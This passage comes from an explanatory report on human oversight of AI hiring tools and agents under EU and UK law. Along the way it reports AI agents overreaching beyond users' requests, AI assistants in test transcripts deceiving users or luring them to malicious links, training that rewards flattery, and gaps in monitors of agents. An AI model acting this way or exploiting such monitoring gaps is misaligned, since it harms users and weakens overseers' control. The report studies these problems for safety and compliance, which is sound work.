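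The colours in effect work as a flagging tool that directs her to the wrong files. If the tool wrongly marks a strong candidate red, she is least likely to look at that file. She concentrates on the green files, where she might catch a weak applicant with an inflated score, but an interview would probably have exposed that mistake anyway. A tool built to find doubtful scores would at least have sent her some of the red files.

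The ICO gives a contrasting example of meaningful involvement, in which a recruiter reviews every score and profile, including the candidates' answers, and can also consult CVs before deciding.

The study relied on voluntary engagement rather than an audit, and the ICO does not publish how many of the employers fell short. Employers who agree to discuss their hiring tools with a regulator are probably not the most careless, so the problem may well be more common than the study suggests. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent reported fully automating rejections.

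According to the ICO, employers can either involve a human meaningfully in every decision about a candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, predicts that involving a human for every candidate will often be impractical at high volume and that many employers will have to provide the safeguards instead.

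An employer with a flagging tool might want to have a recruiter review the 170 flagged applicants and give the other 830 a right to request human review. But the ICO wants employers who involve a human to do so consistently for all candidates within a hiring stage, and a flagging tool is designed to treat candidates differently within a stage. The employer could try to split the stage in two, with an automated sift followed by human review of doubtful cases, but it would then have to tell applicants plainly that their application might not be seen by a human.

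### Approval prompts for AI agents

The recruiter can review the scoring model's hiring decisions as a list. An AI agent, however, carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as email, a web browser or a computer's command line. If the employer replaced the scoring model with an agent that reads applications, checks references, writes to applicants and updates personnel files, the recruiter would have to oversee hundreds of actions an hour, nearly all of them harmless.

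Developers commonly handle this with approval prompts. The agent pauses, shows the action it is about to take, and continues only if the user allows it. Most of the evidence on these prompts comes from coding agents, which usually fall outside both legal tests because they are not high-risk systems and do not make decisions about people. But an approval prompt is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, so experience with coding agents suggests how well such a gate would work elsewhere.

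Human reviewers have so far done poorly at catching dangerous commands. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once per session, the vendor's test replaced the text of an ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

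Fatigue therefore explains only part of the failure. Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfect, but these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands while they were still fresh. Fewer prompts might have kept them catching 17 per cent, which is still very low. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in its classifier doing well, so people who guard their own files may do better, though they would have to do far better to match the classifier.

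The testers also added little to the classifier. They caught only six of the 116 commands that it missed, so together they would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers approved 800 of those 937, so if the classifier had passed them on as ordinary prompts instead of blocking them, about 85 per cent would have gone ahead. A clear warning in the prompt would presumably have reduced that share.

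When the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. The system returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode, now the default on several Anthropic plans, comes closer to replacing the human reviewer than to helping her. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

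An experiment with ordinary users gave a less lopsided result. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these seven. Another group, with an AI filter that approved eight routine actions and left ten for them to decide on, blocked 53.9 per cent.

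The filter in that experiment showed users all seven overreaching actions, a detection rate of 100 per cent. It also let people spend about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of eight. Yet the group with the filter blocked no more than the group without it. The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so the filter had little fatigue to relieve, and its benefits might appear over a full working day. Some of the overreach was also fairly welcome. More than four in five people in each group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to.

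A third group set standing rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask", rather than "allow" or "never", for 81 per cent of the rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, and blocked only about 40 per cent of all overreaching actions. Yan recruited extra people for this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is somewhat weaker. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, which is a reason not to accept a reviewer's confidence as evidence that she is in control.

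Approval prompts can also fail because they contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt may show a short, routine-looking command that starts a script, but not what the script does. Even an attentive reviewer could not judge from that prompt whether the command is safe.

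Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. They also described agents that did more than asked without exceeding their permissions. An employer might let its hiring agent email applicants, expecting it to send interview invitations, and find that it has also sent rejections. No prompt would appear, because the agent had permission to send email.

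People seem to review a plan for a whole task more carefully than a single action. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because most prompts concern safe commands and people may reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it is dangerous. Still, people can form an opinion about a plan, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans before execution among the alternatives to approving each action, along with flagging irreversible actions and letting people redirect an agent in the middle of a task. An approved plan helps only if the agent follows it, so someone or something has to check that it does.

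### Alerts that arrive after the action

A monitor lets the agent carry on working and raises an alert when something looks wrong. The human is then a switch instead of a gate, and the protection she offers depends on how fast she can react. Suppose an agent acts every five seconds, the monitor needs 30 seconds to raise an alert, and the recruiter needs ten minutes to notice it, understand it and stop the agent:

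12 actions per minute × 10.5 minutes = 126 actions

If the monitor can halt the agent by itself, the number of rejection emails falls to six. That is a big improvement, but nobody can unsend those six emails. Measures that take effect only after an alert, such as those in the draft European standard on human oversight, work best where people can reverse whatever happened in the meantime.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent continues. An action may therefore be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. For some types of request, the system can alert developers but does not stop anything automatically. OpenAI warns that its monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and it tells developers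 to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

The alert may name a category of concern, but it contains no transcript and sometimes no reason. The recipient has to find the records, compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do, and check for changes the agent has already made. Ten minutes is probably too little time for this, especially if the employer has not kept its own records of the agent's actions.

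Even a good monitor will also produce mostly false alerts if real problems are rare. In the hiring example, one decision in ten was wrong, and 80 of the 170 flagged files contained a real error. If the scoring model improves until only ten of its 1,000 decisions are wrong, the same tool flags eight of the ten, along with 99 correct decisions. The recruiter then finds about 12 false alarms for every real error.

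With agents, the proportions can be far worse. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor has the error rates that Anthropic measured for its full classifier. For every 10,000 actions, it would raise about 40 false alarms and, on average, fewer than one real one. A reviewer who dismissed every alert would be right about 98 per cent of the time. Even a diligent reviewer can develop alert fatigue this way, because she learns from experience that the alerts are usually wrong. A safer primary system can therefore leave its human overseer worse prepared for the rare serious failure.

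Developers can reduce false alarms by having more AI systems examine each alert before a person does. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several automated layers that come before the human response. Such layers save human attention, but if each examines only what the previous one passed on, their misses add up. If three layers each pass on 90 per cent of the real problems they receive, only 73 per cent reach a human. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), Rein and Kaufman, two testers from outside the company, found gaps in the system OpenAI was using to monitor its own agents in July 2026.

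### The argument that oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these problems get worse over time because "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared to take over when the machine fails.

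They think AI agents make this worse in several ways. The person approving an agent's actions is usually also its user, who wants the task finished but has to judge each step as an expert would. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, so people rely on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also practise the underlying work less, and newcomers may never learn it well enough to notice a mistake.

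Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later versions on them. A tired overseer approves whatever is easy to approve, so training on her approvals would favour confident summaries and simple plans that are quick to skim. These in turn make careful review less likely, even if no developer intends that result.

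The evidence for these claims is uneven. The decline within a single session is well supported, and Anthropic's trial is a fairly dramatic example of it. The claim that overseeing agents for months weakens a person's skills rests more on studies of other kinds of automation, early research on people who write with AI, and developers' own accounts. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a risk, not as something anyone has measured in a deployed agent.

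In answer to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, the paper argues that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. Figures from Claude Code suggest that people adapt by turning the checks off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic considers many of those rules practically equivalent to allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

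Mitchell and colleagues partly accept a second objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they point out that explanations can be wrong, people rarely study them in detail, and no interface eliminates the fatigue of a long session. They also reject the idea that better-aligned AI will soon make oversight unnecessary, since current laws require it regardless.

The proposed remedies treat the overseer's attention as a limited resource that the employer has to manage. The agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, instead of asking about each one. At important points, the reviewer could record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between assisted and unassisted work, and avoid choosing an overseer who benefits when the agent's output is approved. Some of these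 measures are cheap, but regular unassisted work is expensive because it means paying for labor the employer bought the AI to avoid.

Anthropic largely agrees with Mitchell and colleagues about the problem but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Anthropic moved most approvals from the human to a classifier, while Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to redesign the human's job so that she can do it well. Anthropic's trial doesn't settle which approach is better, because it compared the classifier with people clicking through ordinary prompts. A rested reviewer with five well-explained decisions a day might do far better than 13.6 per cent, but she could review only those five, and software would have to choose them.

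An organisation can largely decide how to review a coding agent's actions on the evidence about safety. An employer whose agent rejects job applicants has less freedom. Moving the approvals to a classifier might prevent more wrong rejections, but the rejections would then be automated decisions under data protection law. Batching raises a similar problem. A recruiter who reads a clear account of 40 rejections and approves them with one click may be overseeing the agent sensibly, but she has not taken a real part in each decision.

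## Scalable oversight methods and their trials with human judges

Scalable oversight covers methods meant to let people supervise AI whose work they could not judge well unaided, usually with help from more AI. A recruiter with enough time could check most scores and summaries herself, but some AI output would be beyond her even then. For example, an AI system might examine footbridge designs from applicants for an engineering job and report that one of the bridges would collapse under a crowd. A recruiter who is not an engineer could read the whole report and still not know whether to believe it.

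Researchers developed these methods mainly to train AI, not to comply with oversight laws. If the people who rate a model's outputs for training can't tell correct answers from merely convincing ones, the model learns to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites misleading information and flattery as examples of what such training can reward. Most trials therefore measure how often the human judge reaches the right answer.

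### How the four methods work

In critique, one model writes a report that the bridge would collapse, and the same model or a second one lists flaws in the report. The recruiter then decides whether the flaws are real. She might never notice that the report ignores a support cable, but she can probably confirm the omission after reading about it in the critique. If the critique is also too hard for her to judge, a model can criticise the critique. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues studied models that criticise their own answers, and in 2024 McAleese and colleagues presented CriticGPT, an AI critic.

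In debate, two copies of a model take opposite sides and answer each other for a fixed number of rounds. One argues that the bridge would collapse, the other that it would stand, and the recruiter, acting as judge, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in 2018. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which would give the honest side an advantage even when the judge knows less than both debaters.

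Decomposition splits a question into parts that a person can handle. A question about a bridge, for example, might be split into what load it has to carry and how strong its steel is. People answer some parts, AI answers the others, and a person or an AI combines the answers. In 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described a version in which AI learns to reproduce and extend the reasoning people do in these small steps.

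Confidence-based routing is a flagging tool that lets the AI decide most items and sends people only those where it is unsure of its own answer. It comes from machine-learning research in 2017 and 2018 on models that decline to answer or defer to an expert.

### Critiques

Few trials have tested critiques on people. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual humans, but people who worked with it did not do better than the AI alone. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) is more encouraging. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, a small model got 46.1 per cent right. People got 53.1 per cent right at the critique stage and 56.3 per cent at the next stage, which used critiques of critiques. Their confidence also rose from stage to stage, which is welcome only if their accuracy keeps up, and at 56 per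 cent they still had plenty of reason to doubt their answers.

A shared critique may also make reviewers less independent of each other. In a feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference submission based on one AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to prove much, and readers of the same critique might agree more even if a person had written it.

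### Debate

The evidence for debate is better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 as true or false. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Two copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources argued for three rounds, and the judge could question them. Accuracy rose from 63.2 per cent before the debate to 70.1 per cent after it. In other sessions, a single AI adviser argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, which was right about half the time, and accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

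The single adviser was persuasive whichever side it took. When it argued for the right answer, judges who had started out wrong ended up right in about three-quarters of sessions. When it argued for the wrong answer, judges who had started out right ended up wrong in about half. Judges with mainstream views were less likely to give up a correct answer in debate, doing so in 8.6 per cent of sessions, compared with 22.9 per cent with one adviser. Among the sceptics, there was no clear difference between the two methods.

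*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, with 507 people, a newer model as debater and scientific topics that few people know much about. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, so they were still wrong about two times in five. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be chance. The 16-point gain from debate is less useful than it looks, because the debate group started below the 50 per cent that guessing would produce.

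Combining the votes of small groups of judges, with more weight given to confident judges, helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. People who discussed the debate with each other did not become more accurate. They were right 63.0 per cent of the time beforehand and 62.2 per cent afterwards.

Earlier trials, which Carro and colleagues review, suggest that debate helps most when the debaters know something that the judge does not. Debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could draw on a text that the judge could not see. When the debaters had no such advantage, AI judges in a broad comparison by Kenton and colleagues did not consistently do better after a debate than when they answered directly. Debate also takes effort to read. Jain and colleagues tried a one-round version in which fact-checkers saw a full case for each verdict, and it neither helped nor hurt. The text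 was twice as long as in any other version, so the fact-checkers may have ignored it.

### When people know that the AI is usually right

Debate can easily outperform an adviser that is wrong half the time. Most organisations would not buy such a tool, and their reviewers know that the AI is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recreated that situation by telling people that the model was correct most of the time, but not always.

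In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first guessed alone and were right about 55 per cent of the time. After questioning GPT-3.5, which answered three of the four questions correctly, they were right 71 per cent of the time. They would have scored 75 per cent by always accepting the model's answer.

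Half of them also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation, much like a one-round debate. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs a proper test.

Each participant had one question on which the model was wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly anyway. In 20 of those cases, the model had given arguments for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people noticed contradictions in the model's answers, worked out the right answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. Looking for contradictions is sensible, but it will work less well on models whose wrong answers are consistent with each other.

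The second study gave people much better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right three times in four, and half also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to check. The suggestions did not help, as those who had them were right 73 per cent of the time and the others 74 per cent. Part of the problem was the quality of the suggestions, since experts thought only about 40 per cent of them would help a non-expert.

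After roughly 16 hours of research each, people did about as well as if they had accepted every answer. A separate group of ten, who researched without AI, also averaged 73 per cent, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A participant who confirmed one true detail in a wrong answer may have counted it as support for the conclusion. Ruth, who opens every file, could do the same with an applicant who scored 31. She might find the two-year gap in the CV and feel surer of the score, although the gap doesn't show that 31 is right.

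A recruiter may not learn from such mistakes either, because she rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people could adjust to an assistant's reliability only when they found out the true answers.

Bowman and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in 2022, when they found that people who consulted a model did better than the model alone or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when they had more than one exchange with the model. The original gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That works only as long as people know things the model doesn't, and models have improved a great deal since 2022.

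### Evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind's fact-checking study is the most useful of these trials for designers of review screens. Jain and colleagues collected 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models and had both people and an AI fact-checker rate each one as accurate or inaccurate. The fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed.

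The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of all sentences, and the majority vote of several people on 80.6 per cent. But its confidence was 62 per cent or lower on 280 sentences, and there people did better, with 71.3 per cent against 60.5. Routing only those sentences to people therefore raises overall accuracy by the share routed times the difference in accuracy:

280 ÷ 1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

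That brings the total to 89.3 per cent. The researchers chose the 62 per cent cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain on new sentences might be a little smaller.

They then varied how much of the AI's work people saw on the low-confidence sentences. One group saw only the search results and quotes, not the AI's verdict. Their accuracy was 79.3 per cent where the verdict was right, compared with 71.3 per cent for unaided people, and 64.0 per cent where it was wrong, compared with 61.5 per cent, so the evidence did no measurable harm. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better where the AI was right, at 86 per cent, but significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong. Adding a confidence score to the verdict also led to over-reliance, while the verdict alone had no significant effect of this kind. These results occurred even though the screen warned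 people that the AI could be mistaken.

This is probably because a quote can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. The law students who checked debt cases also had quotes, but they saw a recommendation too. When Jain and colleagues gave people the evidence and again sent them only the low-confidence sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent, better than either the AI or people alone. An employer could copy this cheaply by showing Ana the relevant passages of an application and hiding the score until she has decided.

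The benefit disappeared in a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice and unaided accuracy on all sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. The evidence no longer helped them on the low-confidence sentences, and the full display with reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall. An employer that tests a tool on new recruiters can't assume it will still help them a year later.

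### Top-two answers, subtasks and harder routing

A follow-up with a wider range of tasks was less successful. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested routing on questions ranging from long stories and graduate-level science to transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini alone answered 68.9 per cent correctly and the best routing method 69.3 per cent, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance in this study.

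There was little to gain from sending items to people, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of items. The AI's confidence also did not identify those items. On the deception transcripts, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. This is a serious weakness because people and the AI often caught different things on two of the three deception datasets. In one, people noticed an assistant trying to get a researcher's email address, which the AI missed, while the AI noticed suspicious links that people missed. The researchers suggest using the type of threat, rather than the AI's confidence, to decide which items to send to people.

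They also tried two kinds of help on the 122 questions where the AI was least confident. One group saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For another group, the AI split each question into about nine subtasks on average. People had to answer the subtasks on which the AI was unsure, roughly one in five, and the AI then combined everything into a final answer.

| Help | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
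|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The only statistically significant improvement over no help was a 17.4-point gain when people saw the AI's top two answers and the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but people with the suggestions did no worse on those questions than people without them, so it would be more accurate to say that the suggestions did not help people catch errors. On some questions, though, most unaided people were right and the suggestions led most assisted people to a wrong answer.

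Subtasks helped with questions that need several facts, which people could look up one at a time. On the deception transcripts, they produced no correct answers. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split the transcript into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and cats, none of which covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. An employer could make the same mistake by splitting the review of an application into questions about dates and degrees. The recruiter might answer all of them correctly without anyone checking whether the score was fair.

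The subtask results don't show over-reliance, and the reason is unclear. The main text's explanation is that people didn't see the model's answers, but in the description of the interface, an AI answer appears beside each subtask.

### What these methods could contribute to legal oversight

A person can do well in these trials without having anything the laws require. The judge of a debate doesn't need to understand how the debaters work, can't stop them, and has no authority over anyone's job application. On the other hand, a recruiter with excellent training and full authority might be wrong as often as these judges.

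Training also needs human ratings for only a sample of outputs. Suppose a judge rates 5,000 of the scoring model's outputs in June, and the developer uses the ratings to improve it. An applicant in December may get a fairer score as a result, but no human has taken part in the decision on that applicant, and the judge can't reverse it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes its use of debate as a way to label rewards for training, "not mainly as human assistance".

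In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges that imitated people with different backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for human judges. A developer might reasonably switch to AI judges for training, but an employer can't replace its human overseers with AI, because Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require natural persons.

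The text of Article 14 does not require human-AI complementarity, where the two together do better than either alone, although Jain and colleagues describe it as a requirement for effective oversight under the article. A technician who stops a faulty model reduces risk, as Article 14 intends, even if she could never score applicants better than the model does. But an overseer who overrides correct outputs adds risk, so the effectiveness of her oversight depends partly on her accuracy.

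The table shows which legal elements the methods could support. With any method, the employer would still have to give the reviewer training, time and authority. None of the methods includes a way to stop the system.

| Method | Legal element it could support | What it leaves unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Interpreting the output correctly, and grounds for overriding it (AI Act) | An independent view, if she defers to the critic instead of the primary system |
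| Evidence without a verdict | Considering the relevant data (data protection law) | Any data that the search did not find |
| Debate | Awareness of automation bias, and grounds for overriding the output (AI Act) | Her own look at the data, since the debaters choose what to mention |
| Subtasks | A real human part in establishing some of the facts (data protection law) | The decision itself, if a model combines the answers |
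| Confidence-based routing | Monitoring in proportion to risk (AI Act) | Any human part in the decisions that the AI keeps, and errors it makes confidently |

When a review is split into subtasks, an employer could fix much of the problem by letting the recruiter combine the answers. In the version that Xu and colleagues tested, the model combined them. A person could therefore answer her subtasks perfectly and influence the decision, but she could not alter it, which the ICO's draft guidance expects a reviewer to be able to do.

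Debate conflicts more awkwardly with data protection law because it seems to work best when the judge can't see the source material. A recruiter who decides without seeing the application has the same difficulty as Ana with her summaries. A recruiter who reads both the application and the debate is in a much better legal position, but the debate may then improve her accuracy less.

Routing by confidence would miss the scoring model's six-point penalty for foreign degrees if the model applied it with full confidence, because the penalty would not cause any applications to be sent to the recruiter.

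These trials give some support to the rule that two people must "separately" verify a biometric match. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, combining independent votes improved accuracy, but discussion did not. Two officers should therefore record their conclusions before they talk, and preferably before either reads an AI critique.

For hiring, the most promising arrangement combines two of the methods. The recruiter would first see passages from the application, with links to the full file but no score, and make a provisional decision. An AI critic would then point out anything in the file that contradicts her reasons, and she could change her mind. She would take a real part in each decision, and the Commission's draft guidelines favour this order, with the human forming a view first. None of these trials tested that sequence, and it would take far longer than 37 seconds per applicant.

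## The draft European standard on human oversight

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a hiring model effectively. A software company that wants to comply still has to work out how many files one recruiter can oversee in a day, and whether the screen should hide the score until she has formed a view. The draft European standard prEN 18229-3 could answer some of these questions. European standards bodies opened it for public comment in the summer of 2026.

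### What a standard gives the provider

A harmonised standard translates a legal requirement into technical specifications that people can check. For example, an auditor can verify whether the provider of the scoring model ran a test with planted errors, recorded how many the testers accepted, and redesigned the screen if they accepted too many. That is easier than inspecting whether the provider enabled Ana to "remain aware" of automation bias.

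Checkable requirements can also be much weaker than that. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that future compliance tests will fall between simple checklists and experiments on whether oversight works. One possible checklist item is that the overseer knows about her tendency to overtrust AI. Ana's employer could meet that requirement with a ten-minute briefing, and Ana could then approve 1,000 scores in two days.

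The law firm CMS sees a tension in using standards, which are usually optional, to comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. Providers still have a strong incentive to follow the standard, because once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal, systems built to it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. According to the European Commission, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. For example, if a regulator thinks that recruiters accept too many of a model's wrong scores, a provider that followed the standard can point to each clause, and the regulator has to prove that the system still falls short. Without the standard, the provider would have to defend its whole design under the broad wording of Article 14.

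The presumption covers only the requirements listed in the annex that maps each cited standard's clauses to the Act. It would help the software company with Article 14, but it wouldn't show that the employer gave Ana enough training and support under Article 26, or that she took a real part in any decision under data protection law.

### From a combined draft to a separate one

In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards to support the AI Act. These were due by August 2025, but the organisations told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026.

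Work on the standard began in April 2024, and Part 1 originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the working group was still settling comments on that combined text, which it then sent to the Commission. By 11 March, transparency and human oversight had a separate Part 3, listed in the Serbian standards institute's register as *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (ISS, 2026). By the end of May, Part 3 covered only human oversight, and Part 1 now covers only logging.

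Because of the split, the oversight text can pass or fail on its own. But an employer that wants logs of which applications Ana opened may find nothing about such logs in it.

The British standards body published the draft for comment on 30 July 2026 (BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)). Its German counterpart followed on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. No result of this public enquiry seems to have appeared by early December.

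### Skipping the final vote

Normally, national standards bodies comment and vote on a draft during the enquiry, the committee revises it, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote on the final text. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided that the delayed AI standards, which they wanted ready by the end of 2026, could skip the formal vote if the enquiry result was positive. In that case, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the committee will deal with the comments in the next version. The boards also asked for a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

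The announcement doesn't name those six drafts, but the fast track covers key standards that the Commission requested for the AI Act, so it probably includes the one on human oversight. Suppose somebody commented in September that the clause on automation bias ignores AI summaries. If enough countries approved the draft, CEN and CENELEC could publish the clause unchanged and return to the comment later. In the meantime, providers could rely on the clause once the Official Journal cited the standard.

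CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and point out that working groups still see each draft and the enquiry is open to everyone. The Commission also reviews a published standard against the Act before submitting its reference to the Official Journal. It could refuse a clause that plainly contradicts Article 14, but a merely weak clause would be harder to reject.

A draft can also fail its enquiry. A related standard on quality management did so in January 2026, after drawing 1,288 comments, because the countries that voted for it were too few and represented too small a share of the population. CEN and CENELEC then held a formal vote, which closed in June, and adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). If the oversight draft also failed and took as long to recover,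 they would adopt it in about March 2027. The Commission would then have about eight months to review it before the duties for hiring systems start in December 2027.

### What the table of contents shows

DIN, the German standards body, sells the full text of the draft from 105.20 euros. The table of contents is free in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It shows the topics the draft covers but not what any clause requires, so any interpretation based on it is partly guesswork. The substantive clauses take up about 14 pages.

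The draft starts from risk management. The provider apparently identifies risk scenarios, and a clause headed "Reaction timeframe" follows. A recruiter may have several hours to stop a rejection that goes out at midnight, but an AI agent may take more than a hundred actions before anyone responds to an alert. The clause could be very useful if it makes the provider compare how fast harm happens with how fast a person can step in, including the monitor's own delay.

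Another heading is "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so the drafters evidently expect some systems to be too fast for anyone to interrupt. The clause might require automatic limits and halts, or it might only require the provider to document the problem. Article 14 would still require a provider that only documented the problem to let people disregard or reverse individual outputs.

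"Overload and conflict" is the heading closest to Ana's situation. Her employer decides how many files she gets, but the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. However, the provider could state a limit in the instructions for use, such as 85 files per recruiter per day. Deployers must follow those instructions, so the employer could no longer give Ana 500. Such a limit would constrain AI-assisted review more than anything in the Act itself. "Conflict" might refer to two overseers who disagree, or to one person with competing tasks, such as a recruiter who has to watch the model for faults while keeping hiring on schedule.

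**Ways to oversee.** The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. A monthly comparison of scores across groups would be a retrospective measure that could reveal the six-point penalty for foreign degrees. A dashboard watched during the day would be continuous monitoring. Alert-triggered intervention presumably covers monitors and some flagging tools, so the draft seems to allow software to determine when a human looks. The draft's heading for this category doesn't specify whether the provider has to measure how many problems the alerts miss, which is the important question.

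None of these categories covers approving each decision before it takes effect. In Baum and Laux's terms, all of them are switches. The general clause at the start of that part may mention approvals. If it doesn't, an employer could buy a hiring system that follows the standard and still have to add a human to each decision to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR.

**Measures left to the employer.** The draft sets conditions for oversight measures that the deployer, here the employer, carries out. One clause is headed "Limitations on residual risk", so there is probably a limit on how much risk the provider can leave for the employer's staff to catch. That limit would matter if a software company sold a scoring model with a known bias and a manual telling recruiters to watch for it. It is less likely to help with Ana's summariser, because the employer chose that tool and the provider of the scoring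 model may not know it exists.

The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Article 14 mentions only awareness, so a requirement to test would be an advance. It would also fit Laux and Ruschemeier's proposal that standards reflect current research. But the two clauses together take up less than a page, while biometric identification gets about two pages. That is enough space to require a test, but it leaves little room to specify who takes it, which errors it includes and how fast the people tested have to work.

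A provider might test recruiters who see a score and the full application, with five minutes per application. If the employer then adds a summariser and cuts the time to one minute, the provider's result would be a poor guide to how often Ana accepts a wrong score. The test would be useful for AI-assisted review only if it included the oversight aids or was repeated when the employer added one.

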